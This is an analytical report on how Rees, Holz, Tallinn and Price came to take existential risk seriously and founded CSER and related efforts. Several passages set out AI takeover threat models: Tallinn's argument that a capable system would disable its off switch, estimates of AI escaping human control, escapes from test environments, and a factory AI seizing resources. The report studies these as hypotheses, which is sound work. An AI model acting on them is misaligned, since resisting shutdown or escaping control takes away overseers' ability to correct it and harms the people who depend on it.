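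Step 5 is open to the observer selection effect, since only survivors can look back. Bostrom and Tegmark addressed this weakness in their 2005 *Nature* paper by looking at when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed rather late, so they concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind destroy a planet less than once in a billion years on average, which restores most of the reassurance.

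The physics has to be this convincing because even a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to an expected 120 deaths, which no laboratory would accept from an ordinary experiment. No natural record could offer the same reassurance about engineered viruses, because evolution has produced many viruses but does not select for one that is as deadly and as infectious as possible. Rees's alarm about biology is therefore consistent with his calm about accelerators.

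### Rees on intelligent machines

Machines were a small part of Rees's early warnings. In *Our Final Century* he discussed a possible intelligence explosion, but the philosopher A. C. Grayling, reviewing the book in *Apocalypse Now*, summed up its threats as error and terror in "the nuclear, biological and environmental spheres". In the 2006 lecture Rees said that people should keep their minds open, or at least ajar, to the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that machines will soon outthink us, but he spent far more time on viruses.

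When the Cambridge centre was new, Rees told io9 that it was premature to rank one technology above another. By 2017 he was willing to rank them, telling Sergay that he worried most about the misuse of biology and computer networks in the short term, and about climate change and the loss of species in the long term. He said nobody could rule out a computer taking over, but he was "on the side of thinking that it's rather remote". He also described two opposing camps, one that already wants to regulate AI and one that thinks "real stupidity" will be the main threat for the next decade or two, but he didn't side with either.

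Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, described a similar difference among its advisers in the same set of interviews. He said that Price, Tallinn and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised the danger of AI systems that nobody can control, while Rees was particularly worried about engineered organisms.

Rees told Sergay that an off switch might not be enough to control AI, because people might not notice what was happening until too late, and that researchers should develop the technology in an order that keeps it under control. He also had a more immediate concern, that an algorithm might send someone to prison or deny them treatment without being able to explain why. His proposals were much milder than the pause Tegmark's institute demanded in 2023. He was speaking in 2017, the year after a program had beaten the world's best players at Go, and he based his caution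 partly on how clumsy robots still were at moving pieces on a real chessboard. That was a reasonable measure at the time, but a system without hands can still do a great deal of harm through a computer network.

In *Martin Rees*, Fridman's 2022 podcast interview with him, Rees talked about AI mostly as a help to science. He called Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, one of his heroes, and suggested that a machine might work through the ten-dimensional geometry of string theory that is too hard for human brains. When he described his book *If Science Is to Save Us*, due that year, he listed the challenges as climate, biosafety and cyber safety.

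Rees also differs from the others about what would count as a disaster. He thinks electronic intelligences may surpass people "within a century or so" and eventually spread through space. He expects this to start with adventurers on Mars, who will be far from any regulator and will use genetics and electronics to redesign themselves to survive there. He says we should cheer them on. Rees can regard the replacement of human beings by machines, which someone who fears superintelligence may consider a catastrophe, as the next stage of evolution, provided that it happens gradually and away from Earth. For him the great loss would be a catastrophe on Earth that prevented that future.

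The Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and the Sun has about 60 million left, so Rees thinks it absurd to regard humans as the end of evolution. He believes this is the first century in which one species can decide the planet's future, by destroying it or by starting something that lasts for billions of years. Like Bostrom, he uses astronomical timescales to judge how much could be lost, though he doesn't add up future lives. These timescales don't show how likely that loss is.

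### Why he helped to found the Cambridge centre

Sergay ended by asking why "a nice cosmologist and astronomer" was worried about existential risk. Rees said that the subject is extremely important and that hardly anyone studies it, while huge numbers of people study small risks such as carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation. He also thought he was well placed to do something, because he had met people in many fields during his career at Cambridge, led the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) for five years, headed a large Cambridge college and sat in the House of Lords. He said he would feel negligent if he didn't.

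In the interview, Rees did not mention being persuaded by Tallinn, or by any argument about machines. Price brought him and Tallinn together, but Rees was ready to join because he had already come to his own view of the danger. The chance to found a centre came in 2012, with a philosopher and a donor willing to help. The interview is limited as evidence because its publisher, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, was paying for some of CSER's research, which gave Rees reason to present the centre's purpose at its best.

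Rees's second reason, and his strongest, was that he thought only a few dozen people were working on extreme risks. Bostrom made the same point to io9, estimating that the Cambridge project might raise humanity's total effort to secure its long-term future by about a fifth. In a field that small, a few more researchers may achieve a lot. Rees argued that the centre would more than justify its cost if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe by one part in a thousand. That is true if it reduces the probability at all, but nobody can measure whether it does.

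Rees's concern about neglect is also part of a broader view he has held for years. In *Astrophysicist Martin Rees* (Philps, 2019), he called himself a scientific optimist and a political pessimist. He explained his pessimism to Sergay by noting that governments could feed the hungriest billion people with existing technology but don't. If they won't meet an obvious moral duty today, he argued, they won't make sacrifices for people far away and decades ahead. He therefore wants scientists to reach the public, because politicians pay attention to the press and their inboxes.

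### Daniel Holz and the Doomsday Clock

Holz came to the subject through the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rees discussed in his 2006 lecture. Scientists of Rotblat's generation who had worked on the bomb project founded it at the University of Chicago in 1945 to warn the public about what they had made. Its Doomsday Clock, introduced in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight, represents how close civilisation is to ending. Holz chairs the board that sets the clock. On 27 January 2026 the *Bulletin* announced a time of 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

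Holz explained his views a few weeks later to Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. He thinks that the Cold War could easily have ended in nuclear war, and that it would have in most reruns of history. He says that *The Doomsday Machine*, in which the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg describes how little control the leaders had during the Cuban crisis, "should be mandatory reading". Like Rees, he relies on Kennedy's estimate of the odds, so the two astronomers' agreement about nuclear war rests partly on the same source.

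Holz's argument about the present is more his own. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Holz compares what may follow to the three-body problem in physics, in which three objects pulling on one another generally have no stable arrangement. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each want more weapons than the other two combined. For even two of them to succeed, the third would need fewer than zero weapons, so the race would have no natural end. But the argument works only if the countries care about matching one another. A country that only wants enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate can stop well short of its rivals' totals.

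Holz told Shapira he would be shocked if the probability of civilisation ending, from all causes, over roughly a century were below 20%. His estimate centres on 30% to 40%, perhaps as high as 50%. Like Rees, he means the loss of such things as electricity and functioning governments, though some people might still be alive. His estimate is informal. The clock's board reaches its number by discussion and consensus, and Holz is now trying to write down an equation.

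His early finding is that the links between dangers matter more than the separate dangers. Take an illustration. Suppose nuclear war has a 5% chance in a calm century and a 30% chance in one with failed harvests and mass migration, and the second kind of century has a 30% chance of happening. Then

$$0.7\times 5\%+0.3\times 30\%=12.5\%$$

and the danger of war has more than doubled, although climate change has not itself killed many people. This is a good reason not to study each risk alone. It also gives the person who builds the model many more numbers to choose, and small changes in them move the total a long way.

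Holz said he would probably put the chance of AI escaping human control by 2050 at 10% or 20%, with large uncertainties. Shapira had just given his own figure of 50% and asked where Holz stood between one and fifty, which may have influenced his answer. Holz said he would probably have given a different number five years earlier. He has read some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and finds many of the arguments compelling, but says he knows that subject less well than the others. AI systems now show some of the behaviour that people had predicted, which he thinks is a reason to listen to those people.

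The *Bulletin* as an organisation has been more cautious. Rachel Bronson, then its chief executive, said in February 2024 that it was "not yet convinced" that AI was an existential threat. Shapira complained that the 2026 statement doesn't explicitly mention AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Holz answered that the board does discuss them, and that a clock with a single reading leaves no room for nuance. He would welcome a pause in AI development but wouldn't rely on one, and he wants regulation and safety research in case development continues.

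### The course and the laboratory

Holz's mood was part of the reason he went from advising on the clock to teaching about existential risk. He told Rivka Galchen, who wrote about his course for the *New Yorker*, that after a run of thrilling results on black holes, neutron stars and gravitational waves he had "a postpartum depression of sorts" and wanted to do something "that felt relevant". This explains why he gave his time to the subject, but not why he believed in the danger, which he was already assessing for the *Bulletin*.

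Holz and the sociologist James Evans designed their course, Are We Doomed?, before Covid-19 and first taught it online in spring 2021 to more than 75 students, according to the *University of Chicago Magazine*'s *Are we doomed?*. Holz had noticed that when he asked audiences at public lectures who was worried about nuclear war, only people old enough to remember the Cuban missile crisis raised their hands. He wanted students to understand that they should not take civilisation for granted. Holz and Evans's syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (2024), opens with the Doomsday Clock and nuclear annihilation, then covers climate, disease, misinformation and AI. The readings include an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report, the film *Wall-E* and the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who left Google in 2023 and now warns about the technology,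 gave the 2024 lecture on AI.

Holz told Newswise that he and Evans did not come to the class with an agenda. Their Chicago colleague David Jablonski, a palaeontologist, told the university's magazine that humans are hard to wipe out because they live nearly everywhere, and species with wide ranges tend to survive mass extinctions. He worries more about misery than about extinction.

Students also prompted the creation of the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab. They came to Holz wanting to learn about these dangers and act on them, but he had nothing to offer because the *Bulletin* does no research and has no formal link to the university. The laboratory now trains students in the summer and runs projects on nuclear winter, on mapping AI data centres and on repeating published AI safety experiments, some of which have failed to replicate.

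## How was Jaan Tallinn convinced, and how did he recruit academics?

Rees and Holz worried about nuclear weapons long before they gave much thought to AI, but Jaan Tallinn, the programmer who founded CSER with Rees and Huw Price, began with AI. He has said that he was alarmed by the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a little-known AI theorist in California, whose main argument he thought was good. He concluded that influential people would keep ignoring the argument as long as it came only from Yudkowsky, so he looked for people whose reputations would make others take it seriously.

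### Four hours in a café

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia. He told the website Edge that he had expected a bleak career in some institute working out how to kill more Americans. He could already program when he reached university, so he studied physics to broaden his horizons. He then wrote computer games for about a decade before helping to build Skype. The founders sold their shares to eBay in 2005, which gave him money and recognition in the technology industry.

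In a 2015 talk to AI researchers, which the Future of Life Institute published, Tallinn said that he came across Yudkowsky's writings "in 2007 or 2008", but he told Edge that he read them in 2009, during a lawsuit over Skype. They met at a café in California in March 2009 and talked for four hours. Tallinn left convinced that Yudkowsky's main argument should be taken seriously, even though Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Singularity Institute, were outside both industry and academia.

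Tallinn already took the argument seriously, and he told Edge that he decided to give his time to it after considering where his own effort would have the most effect. He described himself as a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. He thought he could make no significant difference to inequality or global warming, but hardly anyone was working on existential risk. Rees gave much the same reason for helping to found CSER.

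Tallinn also told the 2015 audience that research on existential risk was fun, that some of the people involved were the most cheerful he knew, and that the subject often made him the most interesting person in the room.

### The argument he accepted

When an interviewer at Effective Altruism Global in 2018, a conference of the effective altruism movement, asked Tallinn which argument had persuaded him most, he named recursive self-improvement. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which Tallinn had come across on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky wrote for. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the first machine to improve itself in this way would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky asked whether a "Friendly AI" would choose to use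 that power, without concluding that the machine must be hostile, and his institute aimed to create a safe one.

The other half concerns goals. Tallinn borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If you program a self-driving car to get from A to B as quickly as possible, the passengers will arrive covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. Adding the speed limit barely helps. Suppose the limit is 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour. A car that speeds up and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, loses seven seconds compared with travelling at the limit the whole way. A car that does both at 10, roughly the acceleration of a falling stone, loses only 1.4 seconds. The program contains nothing about comfort, so the car speeds up and brakes hard to save the 5.6 seconds. Russell's general point is that a system will push anything its goal leaves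 out to whatever extreme serves the goal, often with bad results for people.

A badly specified goal is only a nuisance in a machine that people can correct. A car maker, for example, would notice the problem and rewrite the program. Tallinn's argument therefore needs both a badly specified goal and a machine that people can't correct. He told Edge that once a system is capable enough to model its makers and work out that it has an off switch, it has a reason to disable the switch, whatever its goal. Recursive self-improvement might bring a machine to that point before anyone had noticed the faulty goal.

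Much therefore depends on how fast AI improves itself, which Good's argument doesn't settle. If improvement is slow, engineers have years to find the faults. In 2018 Tallinn described a scenario in which deep learning, the method behind most current AI, produces systems that match or surpass people but can't understand themselves well enough to improve. He saw no immediate danger of a sudden escape from a laboratory in that case, but he thought the world would still become unstable because humans would no longer be its smartest planners. He said he missed the days of "one fairly crisp idea". His concern now depends less on a single assumption, but he has kept it even though part of the argument that led to it may not hold, and a sceptic may fairly ask what would make him give it up.

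### Looking for bugs

Tallinn says programming taught him to trust logic. A computer can take a billion steps, and its output will still follow from what went in. He concluded that if an argument is precise enough, at least in principle, to turn into code, people should evaluate it without regard to who makes it. By 2018 he routinely looked for a bug in each argument and, if he couldn't find one, gave its conclusion some probability.

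This method catches bad reasoning better than it catches false premises. Correct reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a false conclusion, and the claim that machines will soon be able to redesign themselves is a premise. If a valid argument has five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%. That is easily enough to take the argument seriously, which is all that Tallinn says he concluded in 2009. But nobody had turned Yudkowsky's argument into code, and in 2015 Tallinn urged existential-risk organisations to write code and formal models, because people often mistook their ideas for "post-modernist babbling".

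Other programmers have considered the same argument and remained unconcerned. Tallinn concedes that their training also gives them a reason to doubt it, since programmers expect to be able to stop and debug any program. In *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 episode of the Manifold podcast, he and the physicist Stephen Hsu recalled that the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

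Tallinn may well have been persuaded by the reasoning alone, but he also had some evidence that other people took Yudkowsky seriously. The investor Peter Thiel was already the Singularity Institute's biggest donor. At one of the first AI conferences Tallinn attended, a Google researcher named Moshe Looks told the audience to listen to Yudkowsky, though he found it annoying to admit that Yudkowsky was right. Tallinn's four hours with Yudkowsky in a café also gave him time to judge the man himself.

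### Lending a reputation

Apart from Thiel, almost no influential people were paying attention. Tallinn told the 2015 audience that the arguments needed "reputational support" to be credible to people who judge arguments by their source. He put Yudkowsky's reasoning into his own words and used his reputation as a builder of Skype to give talks about it. He still adjusts the message to the listener. He asks people whether they have children and whether they can program, and he tells parents that the humanity whose survival they are discussing so calmly includes their children. In 2018 he was also presenting AI as an environmental risk, arguing that machines don't need air or a mild climate and that concern for the environment unites people who disagree about politics.

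Tallinn first hoped to recruit the rich, but Thiel told him there was no point. Tallinn told Manifold that he went on to talk to about a thousand billionaires, with very little success. That figure must be loose, since the world had only about two thousand billionaires. Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took up the cause independently of him.

Tallinn convinced Price, whom he met in a Copenhagen taxi, and Price invited him to Cambridge and introduced him to Rees, then Master of Trinity College. Tallinn says that founding CSER "pretty much took care of the reputational problem". He says the centre's "strategically chosen" name, Cambridge's credibility and its distinguished advisory board together make it very hard to dismiss the subject on reputation alone. He jokes that the centre's main contribution has been a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says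 who?" He didn't explain the strategy behind the name, but a centre for the *study* of a risk doesn't commit its members to believing that the risk is large.

Tallinn did not have to convince Rees that existential risk in general mattered. He admires Rees's tact. In 2018 Tallinn called him a politician and said it was fascinating to see how cleverly Rees balanced the "craziness" of his message against how people would perceive it.

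Tallinn used money to gain access to companies in much the same way. In early 2011 he approached Demis Hassabis after a conference presentation, and their conversation led to an investment in DeepMind and a seat on its board. He later invested in another AI company, Vicarious. He called this approach "invest-to-be-heard" because owning a stake let him hang around in the kitchen and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. Both companies signed the 2015 open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. He regards that as a sign of success, though signing a letter required little of them.

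Tallinn told Manifold that at DeepMind he was torn between fascination and his safety work, because he felt that every new invention took years off the time remaining. Investing got him a hearing, but it also funded some of the research he was worried about, and his own account doesn't establish whether the talks in the kitchen made up for that.

### Did the names replace the argument?

The case for Tallinn's strategy is that professors can't read everything, so they usually ignore warnings from strangers without university posts. This is sensible, because most such warnings are worthless. But if the warning Tallinn wanted them to hear was sound, ignoring it was a mistake, and a Cambridge affiliation helped prevent that mistake. Tallinn said he only wanted to remove a bad reason for dismissing the argument, so that people could examine it on its merits.

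The same strategy would have worked nearly as well for a bad argument. Suppose that, of 10,000 eminent academics, 1 in 20 would find the argument convincing if it were sound, and 1 in 200 would if it were not. A recruiter who wants twenty names for a board would have about 500 candidates in the first case and 50 in the second. He could fill the board either way, so a full board is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. Asking 200 of the 10,000 at random would be far more informative, because about ten would agree if the argument were sound and about one if it were not.

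CSER's advisers may have joined without accepting Yudkowsky's argument, since the centre also studied pandemics and climate change. Rees's presence there was weak evidence of support for the argument, because in 2017 he still thought a computer takeover unlikely.

In 2018 Tallinn cited an essay in which, as he remembered it, Price wrote that he had heard the arguments many times and began taking them seriously only when someone with a practical reputation in software did. Reputational support is meant to work this way, but it also means that a philosopher, whose job is to assess arguments, responded to who was making this one. The strategy looks best where a respected name led someone to study the argument and worst where they relied on the name instead. Price went on to write and lecture about the reasoning himself, but most people who saw Cambridge's name in a headline did not.

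Tallinn has answered at length the charge that people have always predicted the end of the world and that those who warn of existential risk are no different. He points to LA-602, a Manhattan Project report in which the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He argues that lumping such scientists together with religious prophets makes sober analysis harder to hear. He told Edge that these subjects do attract cranks, especially at the beginning, but that this is no reason to dismiss the scientists.

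Tallinn is right that a long record of false prophets can't refute a particular calculation, but it is still a reason to start from a low estimate and ask for strong evidence. LA-602 used equations for nuclear reactions to work out an answer, which was reassuring. Yudkowsky's argument had nothing comparable in 2009, so the comparison supports studying the question more than it supports his conclusion. Tallinn also dates LA-602 to six months before the first nuclear test. Physicists did consider the problem before the test, but the report is dated August 1946, a year after it.

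Tallinn asks other people for arguments precise enough to run on a computer, but he could also be careless with numbers that supported his own side. He told the 2015 audience he could argue that each use of the doomsayer argument against scientists or engineers kills a thousand children by making catastrophe more likely. With about two billion children alive, that means each use raises the risk by about 1 in 2 million. The claim was rhetoric, and he offered no grounds for the figure.

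In 2020, Hsu asked Tallinn for the strongest argument against worrying about AI, and he offered two. Powerful AI might solve so many other problems that it is worth the risk, or a superintelligence might leave people alone because almost all the universe's resources are elsewhere and humans would need few of them. He accepted neither argument, but he did not put the probability of either at zero. The first is close to his own reason for concentrating on AI rather than engineered germs, which is that a safe and powerful AI could probably help with biological risk, while solving biological risk would not remove the danger from AI.

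### Inspections, grants and a moratorium

Tallinn now gives most visibly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and has independent assessors recommend grants to him and other donors. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve people assessed applications for him that year, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of CSER, which Tallinn helped to found.

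By late 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in that year's main round, more than twice the upper end of its original estimate. Some of that is Moskovitz's money. The grants recommended for Tallinn to fund include about $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, $1 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt, and at least $775,000 for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Holz's laboratory in Chicago was to receive $19,000 from Tallinn and $310,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting mutual inspections among leading AI laboratories, which would help check one another for security failures such as a system escaping from its test environment.

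Tallinn's views on regulation have changed more than his argument about AI. In 2015 he called politics a very blunt instrument whose side effects usually outweigh its intended effects. In 2019, in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, he wanted governments to prepare to limit large concentrations of computing power, as they limit nuclear materials, but not to impose limits yet. He also vouched for the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. Late in 2026 he told the BBC that he wanted a moratorium on training new models. He argued that AI capabilities were growing exponentially because AI was being used to improve AI. He had read this argument on Overcoming Bias, and now presented it as a description of current events.

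Tallinn expects human extinction in the next few years if nobody acts. Hindustan Times' *Extinction in few years* reports his prediction without that condition, but the rest of the coverage shows that he meant it. *Jaan Tallinn*, from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, reports that he would let people keep using existing AI models while the world prepared to take the next steps more carefully.

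He was a large investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when he said this. Anthropic had listed its shares two weeks earlier, according to HotNews.ro's *Avertisment al unuia dintre principalii investitori ai companiei Anthropic*. ERR reports that critics think large developers call for restrictions to protect their lead, and that others think the dire predictions are meant to draw attention to the companies' products. A freeze that left existing models on sale would favour whichever company had the best one, but it would also stop Anthropic from training the models its future growth depends on, so it is hard to say whether he would benefit financially. His stake can't explain why he became worried, because he met Yudkowsky twelve years before Anthropic existed.

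## Why did Huw Price act after a taxi ride with Tallinn?

Huw Price was the only one of CSER's three founders who took up the subject through another founder. Price, an Australian philosopher who worked on time and quantum physics, already knew the argument that machines might surpass their makers but had not pursued it. In 2011 he shared a taxi with Tallinn, and about fifteen months later Cambridge announced the centre.

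### The taxi

Price told the story in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for the *New York Times*. In a Copenhagen taxi in the summer of 2011, he asked Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds. He thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as of heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases caused a little under a quarter of American deaths that year, so Tallinn was putting his own risk at roughly one in four.

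Price doesn't name the meeting that brought them to Denmark, but it was almost certainly Setting Time Aright, a conference on the nature of time. The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds speculative physics, held it from 27 August to 1 September 2011. FQXi lists Price on the organising committee with Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who later helped to found FLI. The subject suited Price, who had directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney. About 130 scientists sailed from Bergen to Copenhagen on a chartered ship and continued the conference ashore, where the FQXi programme includes Price on a panel about the universe. *FQXi conference 2011* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, mentions Tallinn among the participants, along with several guests interested in AI.

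AI was a topic at the conference as well as in the taxi. Zeeya Merali, who blogged for the organisers, mentioned in *A Turing Test for Free Will and the Rhythm of Life* (2011) that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had been wondering whether AI would eventually cause human extinction. Four future founders of CSER and FLI attended the conference.

Price had heard of Good's intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who thought it so pressing, least of all someone with his feet "so firmly on the ground" in the software business. He was also impressed that Tallinn was doing something about it. As far as the essay shows, Tallinn gave him no new argument. A decade later, in *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024), Price again wrote that the ideas interested him and Tallinn's commitment impressed him. He thought Tallinn was the first person he had met who took the danger seriously.

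Good's paper had been in print for 46 years without moving Price to act, and a stranger's letter repeating its reasoning would have added nothing. Hearing it from Tallinn seems to have made the difference, although Price admits this less bluntly in his essay than Tallinn later remembered. The essay is less clear about whether Price's beliefs changed much. In the terms set out at the start of this report, he already thought the danger possible, and after the taxi ride he thought it worth his time. It is harder to say how urgent he thought it was.

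### Catalyst

Price was about to take up the Bertrand Russell professorship of philosophy at Cambridge. Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war, and Price gives this as a reason the cause seemed appropriate for him. Price already knew Rees, and it occurred to him that he could be a "catalyst" between Tallinn and Rees and the people around them.

Price started small. He arranged for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) to invite Tallinn to give a public lecture, although some of its staff feared that the topic was too "way out" for a distinguished lecture series. CSaP filled every seat before the lecture on 1 February 2012. *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?*, a post on the blog Memex, shows why the staff were nervous. The blogger had expected a talk about internet telephony and got a "fascinating but wayward excursion into Kurzweil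 territory". Price also took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren.

That spring Price, Rees and Tallinn discussed founding a centre. Price told Rees that people thought some of the issues they wanted to study were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said that was why the project was important, since a bad reputation might be keeping serious risks from getting attention. From then on, according to Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, they meant CSER to be a reputational counterweight, using Cambridge's standing and that of their supporters to pull neglected subjects away from the fringe.

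Price therefore arrived at much the same plan as Tallinn, who wanted eminent names to make people listen to Yudkowsky's argument, but he did not share Tallinn's estimate of the danger. He describes the counterweight as a way to find out which neglected risks deserve attention and which people can safely ignore. But a centre that lends its name to a subject to investigate it has already made the subject more respectable, whatever it finds, and withdrawing that respectability afterwards is much harder.

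### Intelligence and the volcano

In the 2013 essay, Price wrote that he had seen no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, and that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic himself. But he thought humanity was nearing the point at which intelligence would escape the constraints of biology, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through it in reasonable shape. He based this view on three propositions.

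1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology.
2. Human intelligence is nevertheless essential to us. It more or less makes us who we are, and it accounts for our success.
3. Technology will probably let us get round the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

Price compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji. People have lived on the same volcano for hundreds of generations, and its height lets them dominate the country around it. Technology may soon be able to change the mountain's shape or build higher ones nearby.

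The claim about accidents is well supported. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy and evolve from whatever came before it. Price puts its energy use at something like 1,000 calories a day, but the real figure is nearer 400, so the constraint is even tighter. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, while signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster, so the brain is nowhere near the physical limit on speed. This doesn't show that the quality of thought could be much higher, and Price concedes that biology may have hit some sort of fundamental maximum.

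Intelligence alone can't account for all of our success. Price says our biological endowment has been essentially constant for many thousands of years, but human control over nature has grown enormously in the past three hundred. Much of that growth must come from accumulated knowledge, institutions and a population of billions, and Price himself says cultural inheritance may play a part. A machine as clever as one person would not have a civilisation's power on that basis alone, but it would be much more formidable if it could read what everyone else had written.

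Together, the three propositions support the conclusion that something fundamental is going to change, but none of them mentions harm. Price argues for concern by pointing out that nobody has good grounds for confidence. A sceptic can answer that nobody has good grounds for alarm either, and that people in 1800 couldn't have shown that electricity would turn out well. Price needs a reason why ignorance should count in favour of worrying, and he spelled one out only ten years later.

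He also isn't sure what would count as a bad outcome. In the essay he asks who "we" would be after such a change, and he admits that his options are poorly formulated. In about 2017 he told Sergay that AI could end the human species in several ways. There might be nothing left, every remaining human might have some machine enhancement, or machines with the qualities we value in ourselves might succeed us, much as children do. He thought a person could reasonably worry about all of these or none of them.

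### The blow to the head and the blow from below

Most of the resistance was to the claim about technology. Some critics pointed to AI's poor record up to 2013, some thought minds differ fundamentally from computers, and some complained that nobody could say what intelligence was.

Price answers the last complaint as a pragmatist, saying we should ask what intelligence does. Roughly, it lets people control their surroundings better than any other species can. If machines could do that better still, the worry would remain even if nobody defined intelligence. He adds that a machine needn't write philosophy or appreciate the sublime to be dangerous. People who study the problem often fear "dumb optimizers", such as an automated furniture factory that works out how to raise its output by seizing resources people depend on.

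On this reply, a machine needs neither consciousness nor good taste to be dangerous, but it still needs broad abilities. A thermostat threatens nobody because it can only control a room's temperature. To take resources from people who object, even for a dumb goal, the factory would have to foresee what they would do, plan around them and cope with situations its makers never considered. A critic who doubts that machines will acquire such abilities therefore still has an argument.

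Price then offers two more direct replies, one of which he calls the "blow to the head". He argues that whatever tricks lifted humans up the mountain, most of them happen inside the skull, where scientists can inspect them. Anyone who understood them would know, at least in principle, how to reproduce them artificially. Price admits that the task may be beyond us for the foreseeable future, but asks whether the reader would bet their grandchildren on it.

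The reasoning is sound and a strong reply to people who think a thinking machine is impossible, but it doesn't show when one might be built. Astronomers understood in principle how to reach the Moon centuries before anyone went. The question about grandchildren shifts the reader's attention from how likely the outcome is to how bad it would be.

In the "blow from below", Price asks how far the critics think AI can progress. Could a machine do what our fish ancestors did, or what early mammals did? Wherever the critics draw the line, they have to name the next thing biology does that no machine could do. Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

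The challenge is fair, because someone who thinks there is a barrier should be able to say something about where it lies. But progress can become impractical without any single step being impossible. If each step cost ten times as much as the one before, a critic could not point to a step that no machine could take, yet the money would eventually run out. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against "never" than against "not for a very long time".

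Price told Sergay that his prediction about intelligence escaping biology had become much less controversial in the four or five years since he made it. He allowed that there might be no single general intelligence, only many machines that each did part of what people do. He thought AGI was a long way off. Surveys of experts tended to put it in the second half of the century, with a very wide spread. Some of his colleagues doubted it would come even in the next century, while others expected it in about thirty years. He wanted people to prepare for the thirty-year estimate because he thought preparing too early would do little harm.

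### The seat belt

Price closes the essay with a comparison he got from Tallinn. Most people agree that it makes sense to wear a seat belt, although a crash is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse. Many still don't wear one in taxis, because they feel optimistic, think caution isn't cool or, in the case of some English people, don't want to hurt the driver's feelings. Price thinks worrying about catastrophe has similar image problems, and he reminds readers that everyone's children are at risk too.

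The seat-belt comparison is a good defence of caution about improbable things, but a seat belt takes only seconds to fasten, and decades of crash records show that it cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of being killed in a crash by nearly half. Founding a research centre takes more effort, and nobody has comparable records for research on existential risk. CSER was cheap, so Price could reasonably use the comparison to justify founding it. The comparison gives much less support to measures that demand greater sacrifices, such as the moratorium on training new models that Tallinn wanted in 2026. Justifying that requires knowing more about the risk itself.

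### When is a credible person's alarm good evidence?

Price may have been reasonable to treat Tallinn's alarm as testimony that the danger was real. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a listener first gives the danger a 5% chance of being real, and judges that a sensible programmer is four times as likely to raise the alarm if it is real. Then

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.05\times 4}{0.05\times 4+0.95\times 1}=\frac{0.20}{1.15}\approx 17\%$$

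That is a big change for one conversation. The listener should still think the danger is probably not real, but a 17% chance of a threat to everyone easily justifies a few introductions and a dinner.

A second worried programmer who had reached the same opinion independently would raise the estimate from 17% to about 46%. But if the second programmer had learned of the danger from the same essays and the same people, a listener who knew about the first alarm would almost expect the second, whether or not the danger was real. If the probability of the second alarm is 80% when the danger is real and 70% when it isn't, the alarm is only 8/7 times as likely in a dangerous world, and it raises the estimate from 17% to about 19%. A tenth such programmer would add no more evidence than the second.

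People who aren't worried are evidence too. If 40% of sensible programmers would be alarmed by a real danger and 10% by an imaginary one, then 60% would stay calm in the first case and 90% in the second. Hearing from three independent calm programmers would bring the 17% back down to about 6%. This calculation holds only if they have thought about the danger. Price had presumably met many clever people who weren't worried about AI, but most of them had probably never considered it, so their calm was weak evidence. In the essay he mentions a Cambridge zoologist who worried about designer bacteria and found AI comparatively far-fetched, though he admitted he was no expert.

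Tallinn's alarm was weaker evidence than a factor of four might suggest, and Price could have known some of the reasons. Building Skype gave Tallinn relevant knowledge of how software misbehaves, but taught him little about when machines will match human thought. His commitment showed that he was sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. He was also looking for listeners. Price jokes that Tallinn's work included talking to philosophers in Danish taxis, so it was not pure chance that Price heard from a worried programmer before a calm one. Tallinn had also taken the main argument from Yudkowsky, so anyone who had already taken Yudkowsky's alarm into account should have given Tallinn's little extra weight.

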